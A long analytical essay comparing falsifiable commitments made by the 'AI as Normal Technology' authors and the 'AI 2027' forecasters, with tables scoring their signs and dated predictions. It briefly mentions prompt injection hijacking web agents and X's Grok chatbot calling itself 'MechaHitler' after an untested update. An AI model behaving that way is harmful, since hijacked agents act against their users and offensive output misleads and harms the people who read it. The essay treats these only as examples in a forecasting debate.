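# What would change their minds: advance commitments by "normal technology" authors and short-timeline AI forecasters, and how they scored

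## The two views and the parts of an advance commitment

In April 2025 two small groups published long, opposing accounts of where artificial intelligence is heading. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They expect AI to change society over decades, about as fast as electricity and the internet did. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is a story with specific dates, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and surpasses people at every task soon afterwards. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander.

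Both groups said at the outset that they wanted their views to be falsifiable. Narayanan and Kapoor declined to give probabilities but tried to make predictions that would reveal whether AI was behaving like a normal technology. AI 2027 includes many figures in its story so that readers can judge years later who was right. An advance commitment is a statement of this kind, made before the evidence arrives. Evaluating one is easier after seeing what each group thinks sets the pace of change.

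### Adoption as the limit

Narayanan and Kapoor describe four stages in a technology's progress from laboratory to society. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation turns methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which for a disruptive technology can require firms to reorganise and legislators to change the law. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a sudden advance in methods does not remove the limits on later stages.

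Their main historical case is the electrification of factories, which they take from the economic historian Paul David. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric dynamos had almost no visible effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from switching to electric power until they rebuilt the whole plant around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. Each industry had to learn how to do this by experiment.

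"AI as Normal Technology" compares games with driving. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself in a few hours to play chess better than any human. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop: better software lets the car drive in more conditions, and the data from those drives improves the software. That loop took more than two decades because engineers could not safely make each round of trials much larger than the last. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also unwritten, so the learning may have to start again in each sector, and sometimes in each firm. Headline adoption figures can hide this slow progress. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but most used it so seldom that it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

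None of this requires AI progress to slow down. In a September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor addressed readers who had warmed to their view after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. They wrote that these readers had possibly misunderstood the thesis, and that a breakthrough the next day should likewise not count against it. This position is consistent, but it makes the view harder to test, because most daily AI news is about what new models can do, which is only weak evidence for or against the thesis. They acknowledge that their claims about the remaining barriers will come under much more strain once AI agents cross the capability thresholds needed for large real-world effects.

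### Automated research as the engine

AI 2027 focuses instead on what happens inside an AI company. It follows a fictional firm, OpenBrain, which trains its models mainly to help with AI research. This is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and those systems speed up the research further.

The AI Futures Project expresses the effect as an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that the company makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier accounts for the time experiments take to run, as well as the thinking and coding. It covers only progress from better algorithms, which the project estimates is about half of AI progress, with the rest coming from growing computing power. If computing power grew at its usual rate, a multiplier of 1.5 would therefore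 make AI as a whole advance about 1.25 times as fast. A high multiplier also doesn't last forever, because research that ran 100 times faster would hit diminishing returns 100 times sooner. A company that would reach a plateau after five to ten years of ordinary work would instead reach it in 18 to 37 days.

The title *AI 2027* names the year the authors thought most likely when they published, but their median dates (those they thought as likely to prove too early as too late) fell somewhat later. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", faster than about four in five of the futures the team had in mind. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to come true, but specific ones give people something to examine, even when any particular one is improbable.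 A scenario this detailed will be wrong on some details even if its main causal claims are sound, and anyone scoring it has to allow for that.

Alexander considers RSI a crux, a point on which the disagreement depends, and was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor had barely discussed it. They replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the systems, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. They also think AI developers are nowhere close to RSI, but their thesis does not depend on that. Even firm proof that AI was speeding up AI research would therefore confirm a central claim of the short-timeline forecasters without refuting Narayanan and Kapoor. The pair warn that positions halfway between the two accounts tend to be incoherent, and say that if their own account is wrong, it will probably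 be "wrong wholesale". The two groups set out some common ground in a joint essay that the AI Futures Project published in November 2025.

### Measures and milestones

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. RE-Bench, for example, consists of research-engineering problems like those that staff at AI companies work on, and its makers compare AI systems' scores with those of humans given up to eight hours. Narayanan and Kapoor accept benchmarks as a measure of methods but object to treating them as a measure of usefulness. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% of bar exam takers, but this is very little evidence about whether it could practise law, because the exam rewards recall and much legal work has no single correct answer. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gave each stage its own measure: benchmarks for capabilities, uplift studies for products,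 surveys for early adoption and economic indicators for the longer adaptation that follows.

A time horizon expresses an AI's benchmark results as a length of task. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, a background paper to AI 2027, took the idea from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. An AI has an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes if it succeeds, on average, 80% of the time at tasks that take a skilled human 15 minutes, though the AI may finish them much sooner. That was METR's figure for Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model of early 2025. A horizon means little without its success rate, because the same model has a longer horizon at 50% than at 80%.

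Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up work, so 2x means the work takes half as long. Uplift on one task can be much larger than uplift on the whole job. If an engineer spends half the day writing code and AI makes the coding instantaneous, the whole job goes only twice as fast. People are also poor judges of their own uplift. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) acknowledges METR's finding that workers systematically overestimated how much AI was helping them.

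The last set of terms describes stages of automation. The AI 2027 authors have largely dropped the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything, because people define it differently. They use a series of narrower milestones instead. The table lists three in the order they expect them, with the working tests from the *AI Futures Model*. The plain wording for the first milestone follows the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

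| Milestone | Plain meaning | Working test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Put to work in late 2025, it codes as productively alone as the company's human coders would without AI, using 5% of the company's computing power |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | It matches the research judgement of a staff whose every member is as skilled as the company's best researcher, using 1% of the computing power, and also qualifies as an AC |
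| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US |

An AC and a SAR differ in "research taste", the skill of choosing which directions to pursue and which experiments to run, and of learning from the results. The step from SAR to TED-AI is the least certain. The authors model AI research in detail but call their translation from research ability to general ability very rough.

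These definitions have changed since April 2025. The first milestone was then the "superhuman coder", which Lifland and Jurkovic said required that a company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it had human research engineers, each finishing tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer. The AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast* associated this milestone with a fivefold speed-up in algorithmic progress. An AC has a weaker efficiency requirement, so it should arrive no later than a superhuman coder. Comparing a 2025 forecast for the superhuman coder with a more recent forecast for the AC therefore makes any postponement look smaller than it was.

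### What a usable commitment contains

A commitment that others can hold someone to has five parts: an observable, a threshold, a date, a judge, and a statement of how far the person would change their mind. Few published commitments have all five. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote in the *AI Futures Model* that he would count fourfold or greater growth in AI revenue in 2026 as evidence for shorter timelines, and twofold or smaller growth as evidence for longer ones.

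That commitment includes an observable, two thresholds and a date, which is more than most commentators on AI offer. But Kokotajlo didn't name anyone to judge the result, which could depend on which companies count and on whether one compares whole years or the annualised rate each December. He also didn't say how much he would revise his forecast, so he could move it by a month or by three years and still keep his word. Threefold growth would fall between the thresholds and wouldn't commit him to anything specific.

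The other parts can fail too. An observable may no longer be measured. Kokotajlo worried that by 2027 METR would have more or less given up measuring time horizons, since longer tasks cost far more to build and to test on humans. A threshold may be exact but fail to measure what matters. The forecasting site Metaculus defined "human-machine intelligence parity" by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science, and its forecasters gave a 95% chance of parity by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that definition too watered down to reveal much about AI's effects. Their complaint seems right, but the questions a stranger can settle from public records tend to be narrow, and people may still argue after the fact about broad ones, such as whether AGI exists.

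### When a sign separates the two views

Even a commitment with all five parts cannot help anyone choose between two views that both lead one to expect the same result. An invented example makes the arithmetic plain. Suppose the sign is that, by the end of 2028, one American hospital in ten lets AI discharge routine patients without a doctor's signature. Suppose the short-timeline view gives this a 60% chance and the normal technology view gives it 20%. Dividing one by the other yields a likelihood ratio of 3, and Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, then takes a simple form:

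new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

If the event happens, a reader who began with odds of 1 to 4 on the short-timeline view ends with odds of 3 to 4. If these two views were the only possibilities, that would be a move from 20% to about 43%, so the reader would still lean slightly towards the normal technology view. If the date passes without the event, the ratio is one half, because the short-timeline view gave that outcome a 40% chance and the normal technology view gave it 80%. The reader's odds then fall to 1 to 8, or about 11%. If both views had given the event a 60% chance, the ratio would have been 1 and the reader's odds should not have changed, however startling the news. These numbers are illustrative, and neither group has endorsed them.

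Much of the evidence quoted in this debate has a ratio close to 1. Short-timeline forecasters expect record benchmark scores, and Narayanan and Kapoor also expect capabilities to keep increasing. In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (2025), Steve Newman tried to avoid this problem by describing the slowest and fastest paths to AGI that he could defend and taking his signs from the differences between them. These signs included whether AI agents would spread beyond early adopters and whether a fundamental new technique would appear about once a year. He argued that slow adoption would not necessarily be evidence against fast progress, because regulation and inertia could hold back the wider economy without holding back AI development itself. He thought the most important difference was how much AI was accelerating AI research, but he doubted that anyone outside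 the leading companies could see it.

### Signs, dated predictions and bets

Someone who names a sign that would change their mind is promising to find another view more likely if that sign appears. A dated prediction doesn't include this promise. If a forecaster writes that a model will reach some score by June, a grader can mark the prediction right or wrong without the forecaster changing their larger view. Sometimes that is reasonable, because a missed revenue figure in a scenario may have little to do with whether AI can automate research, and a correct figure may be one that everybody expected.

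A bet adds an opponent and a stake. The AI Futures Project invited people who disagreed with one of its forecasts to arrange a bet with its authors, and offered $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. Suppose one person gives an event a 60% chance and another gives it 20%. If the first pays the second 40 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event occurs, each expects to gain 20 cents. They must first agree on what to observe, what threshold to use, when to check and who will settle disputes, so a properly drafted bet supplies four of the five parts of an advance commitment. It leaves out how much the loser will revise their beliefs, since the loser only has to pay.

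## What Narayanan and Kapoor said would change their minds

Most of the signs that Narayanan has accepted as reasons to change his mind come from *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Ajeya Cotra that the magazine Asterisk published in April 2025. Cotra was then a senior adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She worries that AI companies will turn their systems almost entirely to AI research, so that the rest of the world feels the results suddenly, within a few years. The two looked for observations that would distinguish their views, and nearly all of these test one argument. Cotra proposed most of them and Narayanan said how much each would change his mind, so the exact conditions are often hers.

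### The speed-limit argument

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the premise that it is hard to anticipate in a laboratory everything that can go wrong with an AI product. Their original essay describes a tool that the health-software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis, so in testing the model was partly relying on a diagnosis that had already been made.

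Developers discover many failures only once a product is in use, and the loop that made self-driving cars slow to develop applies to other products too. Failures supply the data for the next version, which then meets harder situations and fails in new ways. Cotra said, and Narayanan mostly agreed, that this loop is slow because developers have to wait for the data and people are reluctant to act as guinea pigs while the system still makes mistakes. Caution also reduces the data, since a small, careful trial produces few failures to learn from. But Narayanan disagreed that engineers will always have to write special code for unusual cases. He said AI can learn to handle them, though it will often have to learn by doing real tasks inside real organisations.

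Steve Newman wrote in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* that each round of improvement therefore has to wait until the previous one is in wide use. A new product starts with a few adventurous users, and their experience only slowly builds the track record that cautious buyers want to see. Narayanan and Kapoor checked a draft of Newman's article, which is an account of the essay.

The limit matters more for some tasks than others. Narayanan finds OpenAI's Deep Research, which writes reports, more useful than an agent that shops on the web, because a weak paragraph does less harm than a wrong purchase. Cotra suggested that AI might lack only one or two skills, such as noticing its own errors and learning from few examples, and that reliability could come quickly once it reached human level in those. Narayanan answered that he thinks a long wait is most likely but "not logically required".

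### The signs Narayanan accepted

Cotra first asked whether skills that an AI learns where data is plentiful carry over to tasks where data is scarce. If an AI trained mostly on games, code and simulations could book travel competently, developers wouldn't need years of botched bookings to learn from. Narayanan agreed that significant generalisation from games to open-ended tasks, or a truly convincing simulation, would be "very much a point against the speed limit thesis". When she later asked which experiments he would learn most from, he named any real-world capability developed purely or mostly in a lab, such as driving, wedding planning, or drafting an effective legal complaint by talking to the client. Any of these would weaken the claim that AI has to learn such skills in the real world.

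Cotra also imagined a small engineering team whose agent could reliably shop or plan a wedding, but was too slow and expensive to sell because it triple-checked everything. Narayanan said that this would be "super convincing", and that he didn't expect cost to remain a significant barrier for long. A small team lacks a large customer base whose use would reveal failures, so its success would suggest that computing power can substitute for experience with customers. At the time, he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power could make agents reliable without further innovation.

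The best-known sign is a personal assistant that Cotra described. It would appear in 2025 or 2026, be fairly general-purpose, work out of the box, send emails and book flights, and be good enough that Narayanan would want to use it. He said this would "definitely be a big shift" and would significantly change his evaluation. He recalled that when GPT-4 came out, everyone expected such agents within a week. Developers then ran into about half a dozen barriers, including cost, missing context, unreliability and prompt injection, in which text on a web page hijacks the agent reading it. If developers overcame all of these in one or two years, even for one application, he would want to understand how.

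This sign would mainly be evidence against the predicted timescale. It would be weaker evidence against the claim that AI learns through deployment, since a company could build such an assistant from the mistakes of millions of early users. The small team's agent and the skill developed in a lab are better tests of that claim.

Narayanan also said that if a model could learn a new language from a phrasebook as well as it could from extensive training data, he would take that as "pretty strong evidence" that AI can learn from very little. Cotra knew of a similar experiment but found it unsatisfying because it stopped short of real fluency. Narayanan also has an informal test of whether a chatbot understands context. He plays rock-paper-scissors with each new one, lets it move first, wins every time and asks why he is so good. One chatbot replied that he must be good at reading robot minds,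 missing that they had taken turns instead of throwing at the same time. Narayanan doubts that better reasoning can make up for a poor grasp of context, but he said experimental evidence that it could would shift his views.

The next sign would come from inside the AI companies. Cotra imagined that their internal productivity trials, usage logs and surveys showed staff rapidly deferring to AI across broad areas, with AI systems reaching team-lead level, handling procurement and moving significant money. Narayanan called this "really strong evidence that would substantially change my views" on much of what they had discussed. This seems to conflict with his prediction earlier in the conversation that the impact on everyone else would be gradual "no matter what happens inside AI companies". The two statements may be compatible, because an AI company is itself an organisation, with money to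 lose and unwritten habits that AI would have to learn. If AI quickly took over its decisions, the barriers he expects elsewhere would look weaker too.

Narayanan's sign for cybersecurity bears on the pair's argument about misuse. In a May 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, he and Kapoor explained that this argument rests on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more, while their argument about jobs rests on slow diffusion. An attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. Narayanan told Cotra that if the balance in cybersecurity shifted towards attackers as capabilities grew, he would accept that, at some level of capability, people should consider applying the brakes. He wanted to measure that balance with regular contests between automated attackers and defenders, like the Cyber Grand Challenge that the US defence research agency DARPA ran until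 2016.

Cotra pressed Narayanan on biological weapons with a hypothetical trial in which AI talked random high-school students through making smallpox. He preferred to tighten controls on materials, but could see "some version of a pause being warranted" if the evidence was compelling and a pause would keep the capability from attackers. He could change his policy position in this way without giving up his claim of a speed limit.

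### Concessions in writing

Narayanan and Kapoor went further in the joint essay of November 2025, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They wrote that the normal technology view "has failed and/or is no longer useful" if developers build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade. In that essay, strong AGI means AI that can learn, adapt, generalise, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything humans can do.

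Narayanan and Kapoor regard AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment, so they don't expect anyone to produce it in a lab, for example by enlarging language models. They think building it would require feedback from the real world, which would limit how fast it could be developed. Strong AGI by 2035 would mean that developers had not needed this feedback, or had got it much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor thought possible.

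Narayanan and Kapoor allowed that their framework could remain useful if strong AGI came about more gradually, so its arrival in 2045 might do little to settle whether they were wrong. The joint essay also doesn't specify whether "deployed" includes internal use, which matters because the decisive systems in AI 2027 do much of their work inside the company that built them.

The other concession is a footnote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, repeated in the joint essay. After arguing that RSI would not lead to superintelligence, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that "it is more likely that we're wrong if RSI is achieved". They don't say how much more likely, or what would count as achieving RSI. The lack of a threshold matters because their original essay pointed out that AI development already relies heavily on AI, and predicted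 that automation would increase gradually, without a single moment at which anyone achieves RSI. A milestone such as the Superhuman AI Researcher could have served as the threshold.

### Claims that someone could measure

The original essay predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that much of the error in both areas cannot be eliminated, because the events are partly random, and that people already perform close to the limit.

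The self-interest condition makes the persuasion claim harder to refute than it sounds, because Narayanan and Kapoor discount experiments in which participants lose nothing by changing their minds, or lose only a £20 bonus that goes to charity. They also admit that the predictions need to be more precise, since it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a rebuttal from the summer of 2025, accepts that some forecasting error is irreducible but sees no reason to put the limit at the human level. It argues that an author writing in 1980 would have put the limit at professional pundits, one in 2010 at the "superforecasters" whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified, and one in 2020 at teams of superforecasters. The project concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example and may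 not have much room left for improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their guide that they had never meant a fixed number. Better polling and training improve human forecasts, and AI can too, so AI may raise both human and machine performance.

That reply creates a problem for the test. If the human team may use the newest AI, an AI working alone can beat the team only when the humans make their AI's results worse. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique from May 2026, objects to the essay's broader claim that AI is never usefully more intelligent than people working with AI. It calls this claim true by construction, because every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the team. The critique treats the forecasting and persuasion predictions as testable, and they are if someone specifies in advance which tools the humans may use. Another possible test, based on chess, is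 whether the human partner still adds anything. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in chess a person can hardly do better than defer to the machine.

Their claims about adoption are looser. The essay predicts that slow diffusion will remain the norm in high-consequence tasks and calls the adoption rate of new applications "a key metric to track", but it doesn't say what rate would be too fast. Kapoor's forecast for the Mozilla Foundation, *In 2025, AI Adoption Will Continue to Lag Innovation*, named a year but also gave no number. When the AI 2027 authors asked what 2027 would look like, the pair said pretty much like 2025. They declined to describe 2035 or 2045 because they consider such scenarios meaningful only within the other side's worldview. In the joint essay, however, they expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Nobody can confirm that before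 2075, but AI that outperformed people at nearly every job would refute it immediately.

### The signs against the five-part test

Each row below lists an observable and, where Narayanan and Kapoor gave them, the threshold, date, judge and size of update.

| Sign | Threshold | Date | Judge | Size of update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills from games or simulations carry over to open-ended tasks | "Significant" generalisation | None | None | "Very much a point against" the speed limit |
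| A small team builds a reliable shopping or wedding agent, at any cost | The reliability the task needs, with no error rate | None | None | "Super convincing" |
| Someone develops a real-world skill in a lab | "Purely (or mostly)" in the lab | None | None | Among the "most convincing" experiments |
| A general personal assistant works out of the box | Good enough that Narayanan would want to use it | 2025 or 2026 | Narayanan, by implication | "Significantly change my evaluation" |
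| A model learns a language from a phrasebook | Human-level fluency | None | None | "Pretty strong evidence" |
| Reasoning makes up for poor grasp of context | None | None | None | Would "shift" his views |
| AI companies defer broadly to AI | Team-lead level, procurement, significant money | None | None | "Substantially change my views" |
| The cyber balance shifts to attackers | None | None | None | Would accept that a dangerous level of capability exists |
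| Developers build and deploy strong AGI | At least equal to top humans at virtually everything | Within a decade of November 2025 | None | The view has failed or lost its use |
| Developers achieve RSI | None | None | None | "More likely" to be wrong |
| AI beats trained humans at forecasting or at persuasion against self-interest | "Meaningfully" better | None | None | None |

The commitment about a personal assistant comes closest to being complete, and it covers the period to the end of 2026. Its weak point is the threshold, because two people could watch the same assistant book the same flight and disagree about whether it "worked well enough". The person whose theory is being tested also settles that question, by their own preference. Specifying a failure rate, or a share of users who still relied on the assistant after three months, would have made the commitment much firmer.

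The missing dates also matter because the speed limit concerns how long things take. A reliable wedding agent would be much stronger evidence in 2026 than in 2046, but the sign Narayanan accepted covers both.

A judge is what these commitments most often lack, and the one about strong AGI needs a judge most. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that AGI is so imprecise a concept that people may not know whether someone has built it, even after the fact. The joint essay's definition helps, but people could argue for years over the phrase "virtually everything". In their guide, they describe plans to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into an early-warning system that identifies when agents cross the capability thresholds for transformative effects in particular fields. This would provide thresholds and a public record, but it would also make Narayanan and Kapoor judges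 of their own thesis. They also consider the thresholds necessary for such effects but not always sufficient.

### Whether evidence could refute the thesis

The AI Futures Project complained that it could not get Narayanan and Kapoor to state a probability of transformative AI by any date. They had compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, and industrialisation and electrification were some 50 to 100 years apart, so the project suggested they might expect a similar wait. It stressed that this was its own guess.

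Others objected to the word "normal". Cotra had described a world in which chief executives are only nominally in charge and must let AI make all their decisions because every competitor does the same. Narayanan replied, "I think we're definitely headed for that world," though he expected the change to take decades. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks how anyone could call such technology normal. If the thesis allows for AI-run companies, it must be almost entirely about the speed of change rather than the outcome. A commenter on the post made roughly this point and noted that Narayanan had said a working personal assistant in 2025 or 2026 would change his evaluation.

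Narayanan and Kapoor partly invited the charge. In their guide they call the thesis "a very weak claim" and say that many readers find it almost tautological. They regard its core as a causal framework, not a particular forecast. In this framework, a long chain connects gains in capability to effects on society, and benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so there are many points at which to intervene. They have found that many people already think this way without having put it into words, and so look for a more specific claim in the word "normal". Narayanan and Kapoor say there isn't one, and that people should treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies. They state the thesis anyway because the superintelligence worldview contradicts it, and two contradictory worldviews can each seem self-evident to the people who hold them.

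This explains why the framework is worth stating but does little to make it testable. It is hard to imagine an observation that would refute the statement that a technology's effects come through its use. But events could plainly contradict the claim that the chain takes decades, and most of Narayanan's signs concern that claim.

Another difficulty is that the thesis mixes forecast with advice. Newman reduced it to a prediction and a choice. The prediction is that there is no fast path to AI general and intelligent enough to depart from the pattern of past technologies, and the choice is that people won't give up human supervision and other safety measures. Narayanan and Kapoor call the thesis "as much a prescription as a prediction", and allow that human and political decisions could bring about even the AI 2027 future. If that happened, they could say that the theory was sound and people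 had chosen badly. Their concession about strong AGI is valuable partly because it applies even if people choose badly.

Narayanan told Cotra that forecasters get clear yes-or-no results by asking very narrow questions, and that he would rather test whole worldviews. To do that, people would list the indicators each worldview implies, gather data and use human judgement to decide which worldview fits better. He said the speed limit isn't precise enough for a question on Metaculus, but "that doesn't mean it isn't testable". The method is reasonable if people choose the indicators and the judges before the data arrive. The conversation produced a good list of indicators but didn't settle who the judges would be.

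### The AI Futures Project's rebuttal

The AI Futures Project thinks the speed limit reflects how inefficiently today's AI learns. Teenagers learn to drive in some months of occasional lessons, and a few need only ten to twenty hours. Self-driving cars took decades because they needed far more data, but the AI Futures Project sees no reason to assume that future systems won't learn as efficiently as humans, or more so. A commenter objected that people may learn such skills by connecting circuits that evolution had already given them, in which case twenty hours understates the training behind a teenage driver. Even so, AI that learned as efficiently as people would no longer be bound by the speed limit, and Narayanan's phrasebook test is an attempt to measure that efficiency.

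On diffusion, the project argues that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most conservative adopters, when the most aggressive ones set the pace. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis predictor, but one study found that 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without involving their institutions. Another found that adoption among legal professionals had risen from 19% to 79% in a year. In a survey of programmers, 62% used AI to help them code. On caution, the project cites the social network X, which released an untested update of its chatbot Grok that declared itself "MechaHitler". X took Grok down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

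Narayanan and Kapoor declined to reply point by point because they felt that the rebuttal mostly talked past them. Their guide does answer the argument about adoption, saying that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. A majority of doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that figure included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster, and that they had been wrong to dismiss the widespread feeling of speed as mostly a cognitive bias.

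The gap between 76% and 12% shows how much survey results depend on the question asked, so "adoption" is a poor observable until someone defines it. Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument about the general public and the professions, because having used a chatbot at work is very different from reorganising the work around it. But the rebuttal's main argument is about the adopters who matter most in AI 2027, which are the AI companies themselves, governments and the military. The original essay explicitly leaves military AI out of its analysis. AI companies face little regulation, employ people who are very good at using AI and can try a new model as soon as it exists, so most of the usual obstacles to diffusion are weak there.

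Cotra drew a similar distinction in Asterisk. She argued that AI will take a long time to reach the last and most cautious profession, but that the danger depends on where the first explosive consequences appear. Narayanan's sign, companies deferring to their own AI, is a test for this, and outsiders can observe it only if the companies disclose how they use their systems. He and Cotra both supported requiring companies to be more transparent.

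## The dated predictions in AI 2027

Narayanan named signs that would change his mind but left out most of the dates. AI 2027 gives dozens of dates and figures, but it says little about what would make its authors give up their view. Some of the figures are in the story and others are in its footnotes and background papers, and they don't always agree.

### A story as a forecasting method

Kokotajlo had used the same method in August 2021, in a blog post called "What 2026 Looks Like" that described the next five years of AI. The AI Futures Project credits the post with predicting chain-of-thought reasoning (a model writes out its working before it answers), the use of more computing power per answer, export controls on AI chips and $100 million training runs, all more than a year before ChatGPT. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo "got it all right", but listed three exceptions.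 Kokotajlo expected the US to restrict chip exports in mid-2024, and it did so in late 2022. He expected AI to beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, and it did so in 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI propaganda, which didn't happen.

That record is impressive, although the praise comes from Kokotajlo's own colleagues. The 2021 post also left out the hardest part. Kokotajlo had meant to continue to AGI but, in his words, "chickened out". AI 2027 is the sequel, and its last year depends on AI speeding up AI research, which the earlier post did not have to predict.

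The team wrote AI 2027 by describing the first few months, asking what would happen next, and continuing until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. Lifland told the AXRP podcast that they tried to pick the most likely answer to the large questions, but he recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the story's AIs develop.

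The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) explains how such a story can become a commitment. The forecaster writes a detailed path, then later checks whether events are roughly following it or "veering off in a different direction entirely". If events are following it, the forecaster estimates how fast they are moving compared with the story and adjusts the rest of the forecast to match. For example, if eight months of the story take twelve months in reality, the pace multiplier is about 0.67x and the remaining events should take 1.5 times as long as forecast. The project estimated the pace for 2025 at about 65% of the story's, and when it re-evaluated the pace in mid-2026, it estimated 70–90%.

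### The checkable claims

SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software bugs for an AI to fix, OSWorld tests an AI on basic computer tasks, and Cybench is a set of 40 problems from professional hacking contests. Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate. The "leading company" in the table is the fictional OpenBrain.

| Date in the scenario | Prediction | Where the evidence would come from |
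|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI agents score 85% on SWE-bench Verified and 65% on OSWorld | Published scores |
| Mid-2025 | Companies advertise agents as personal assistants, but few people use them | Usage figures |
| June 2025 | The leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | Investment deals |
| End of 2025 | The leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | Company statements |
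| Early 2026 | AI scores 80% on OSWorld, 85% on Cybench and 1.3 on RE-Bench | Published scores |
| Early 2026 | AI makes the leading company's algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast | Company records |
| Early 2026 | The leading company can protect its models only at security level 2, rising to level 3 by mid-2026 | Company records, or a theft |
| Mid-2026 | China starts to nationalise its AI research and puts almost half its AI computing power behind one group | Chinese policy, intelligence reports |
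| During 2026 | The stock market rises 30%, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | Public records |
| End of 2026 | The leading company has $55 billion in annualised revenue and a $2.5 trillion valuation | Company statements, investors |
| End of 2026 | AI research uplift reaches 1.9x | Company records |
| February 2027 | China steals the leading company's best model | US government or company disclosure |
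| March 2027 | The leading company has a superhuman coder, and uplift reaches 4x | Company records |
| August 2027 | A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) arrives, and uplift reaches 25x | Company records |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence: AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task | Probably obvious |

Revenue is harder to check than it looks because the project published several versions of the forecast. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, projected total revenue of $14 billion for 2025 and $45 billion for 2026, with an annualised rate of $50 billion by the end of 2026. The scenario's website gives total revenue of $35 billion for 2026. The figures of $18 billion and $55 billion are annualised rates, which are higher than yearly totals when a company is growing fast. A company whose rate rose smoothly from $18 billion to $55 billion during 2026 would take in about $33 billion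 that year, close to the website's $35 billion but well below Dean's $45 billion. Actual revenue of $40 billion would therefore exceed the website's forecast but fall short of Dean's.

The grading also depends on which company counts as the leader. Dean based the projections on OpenAI's past revenue but acknowledged that another company might lead. If Google led, its AI business would be treated as a separate company. The scenario puts OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and in early 2026 the AI Futures Project judged the real lead to be between zero and two months. A reader commented that no company could be called the leader any more, since each was ahead in different areas, and asked how the project could then grade itself.

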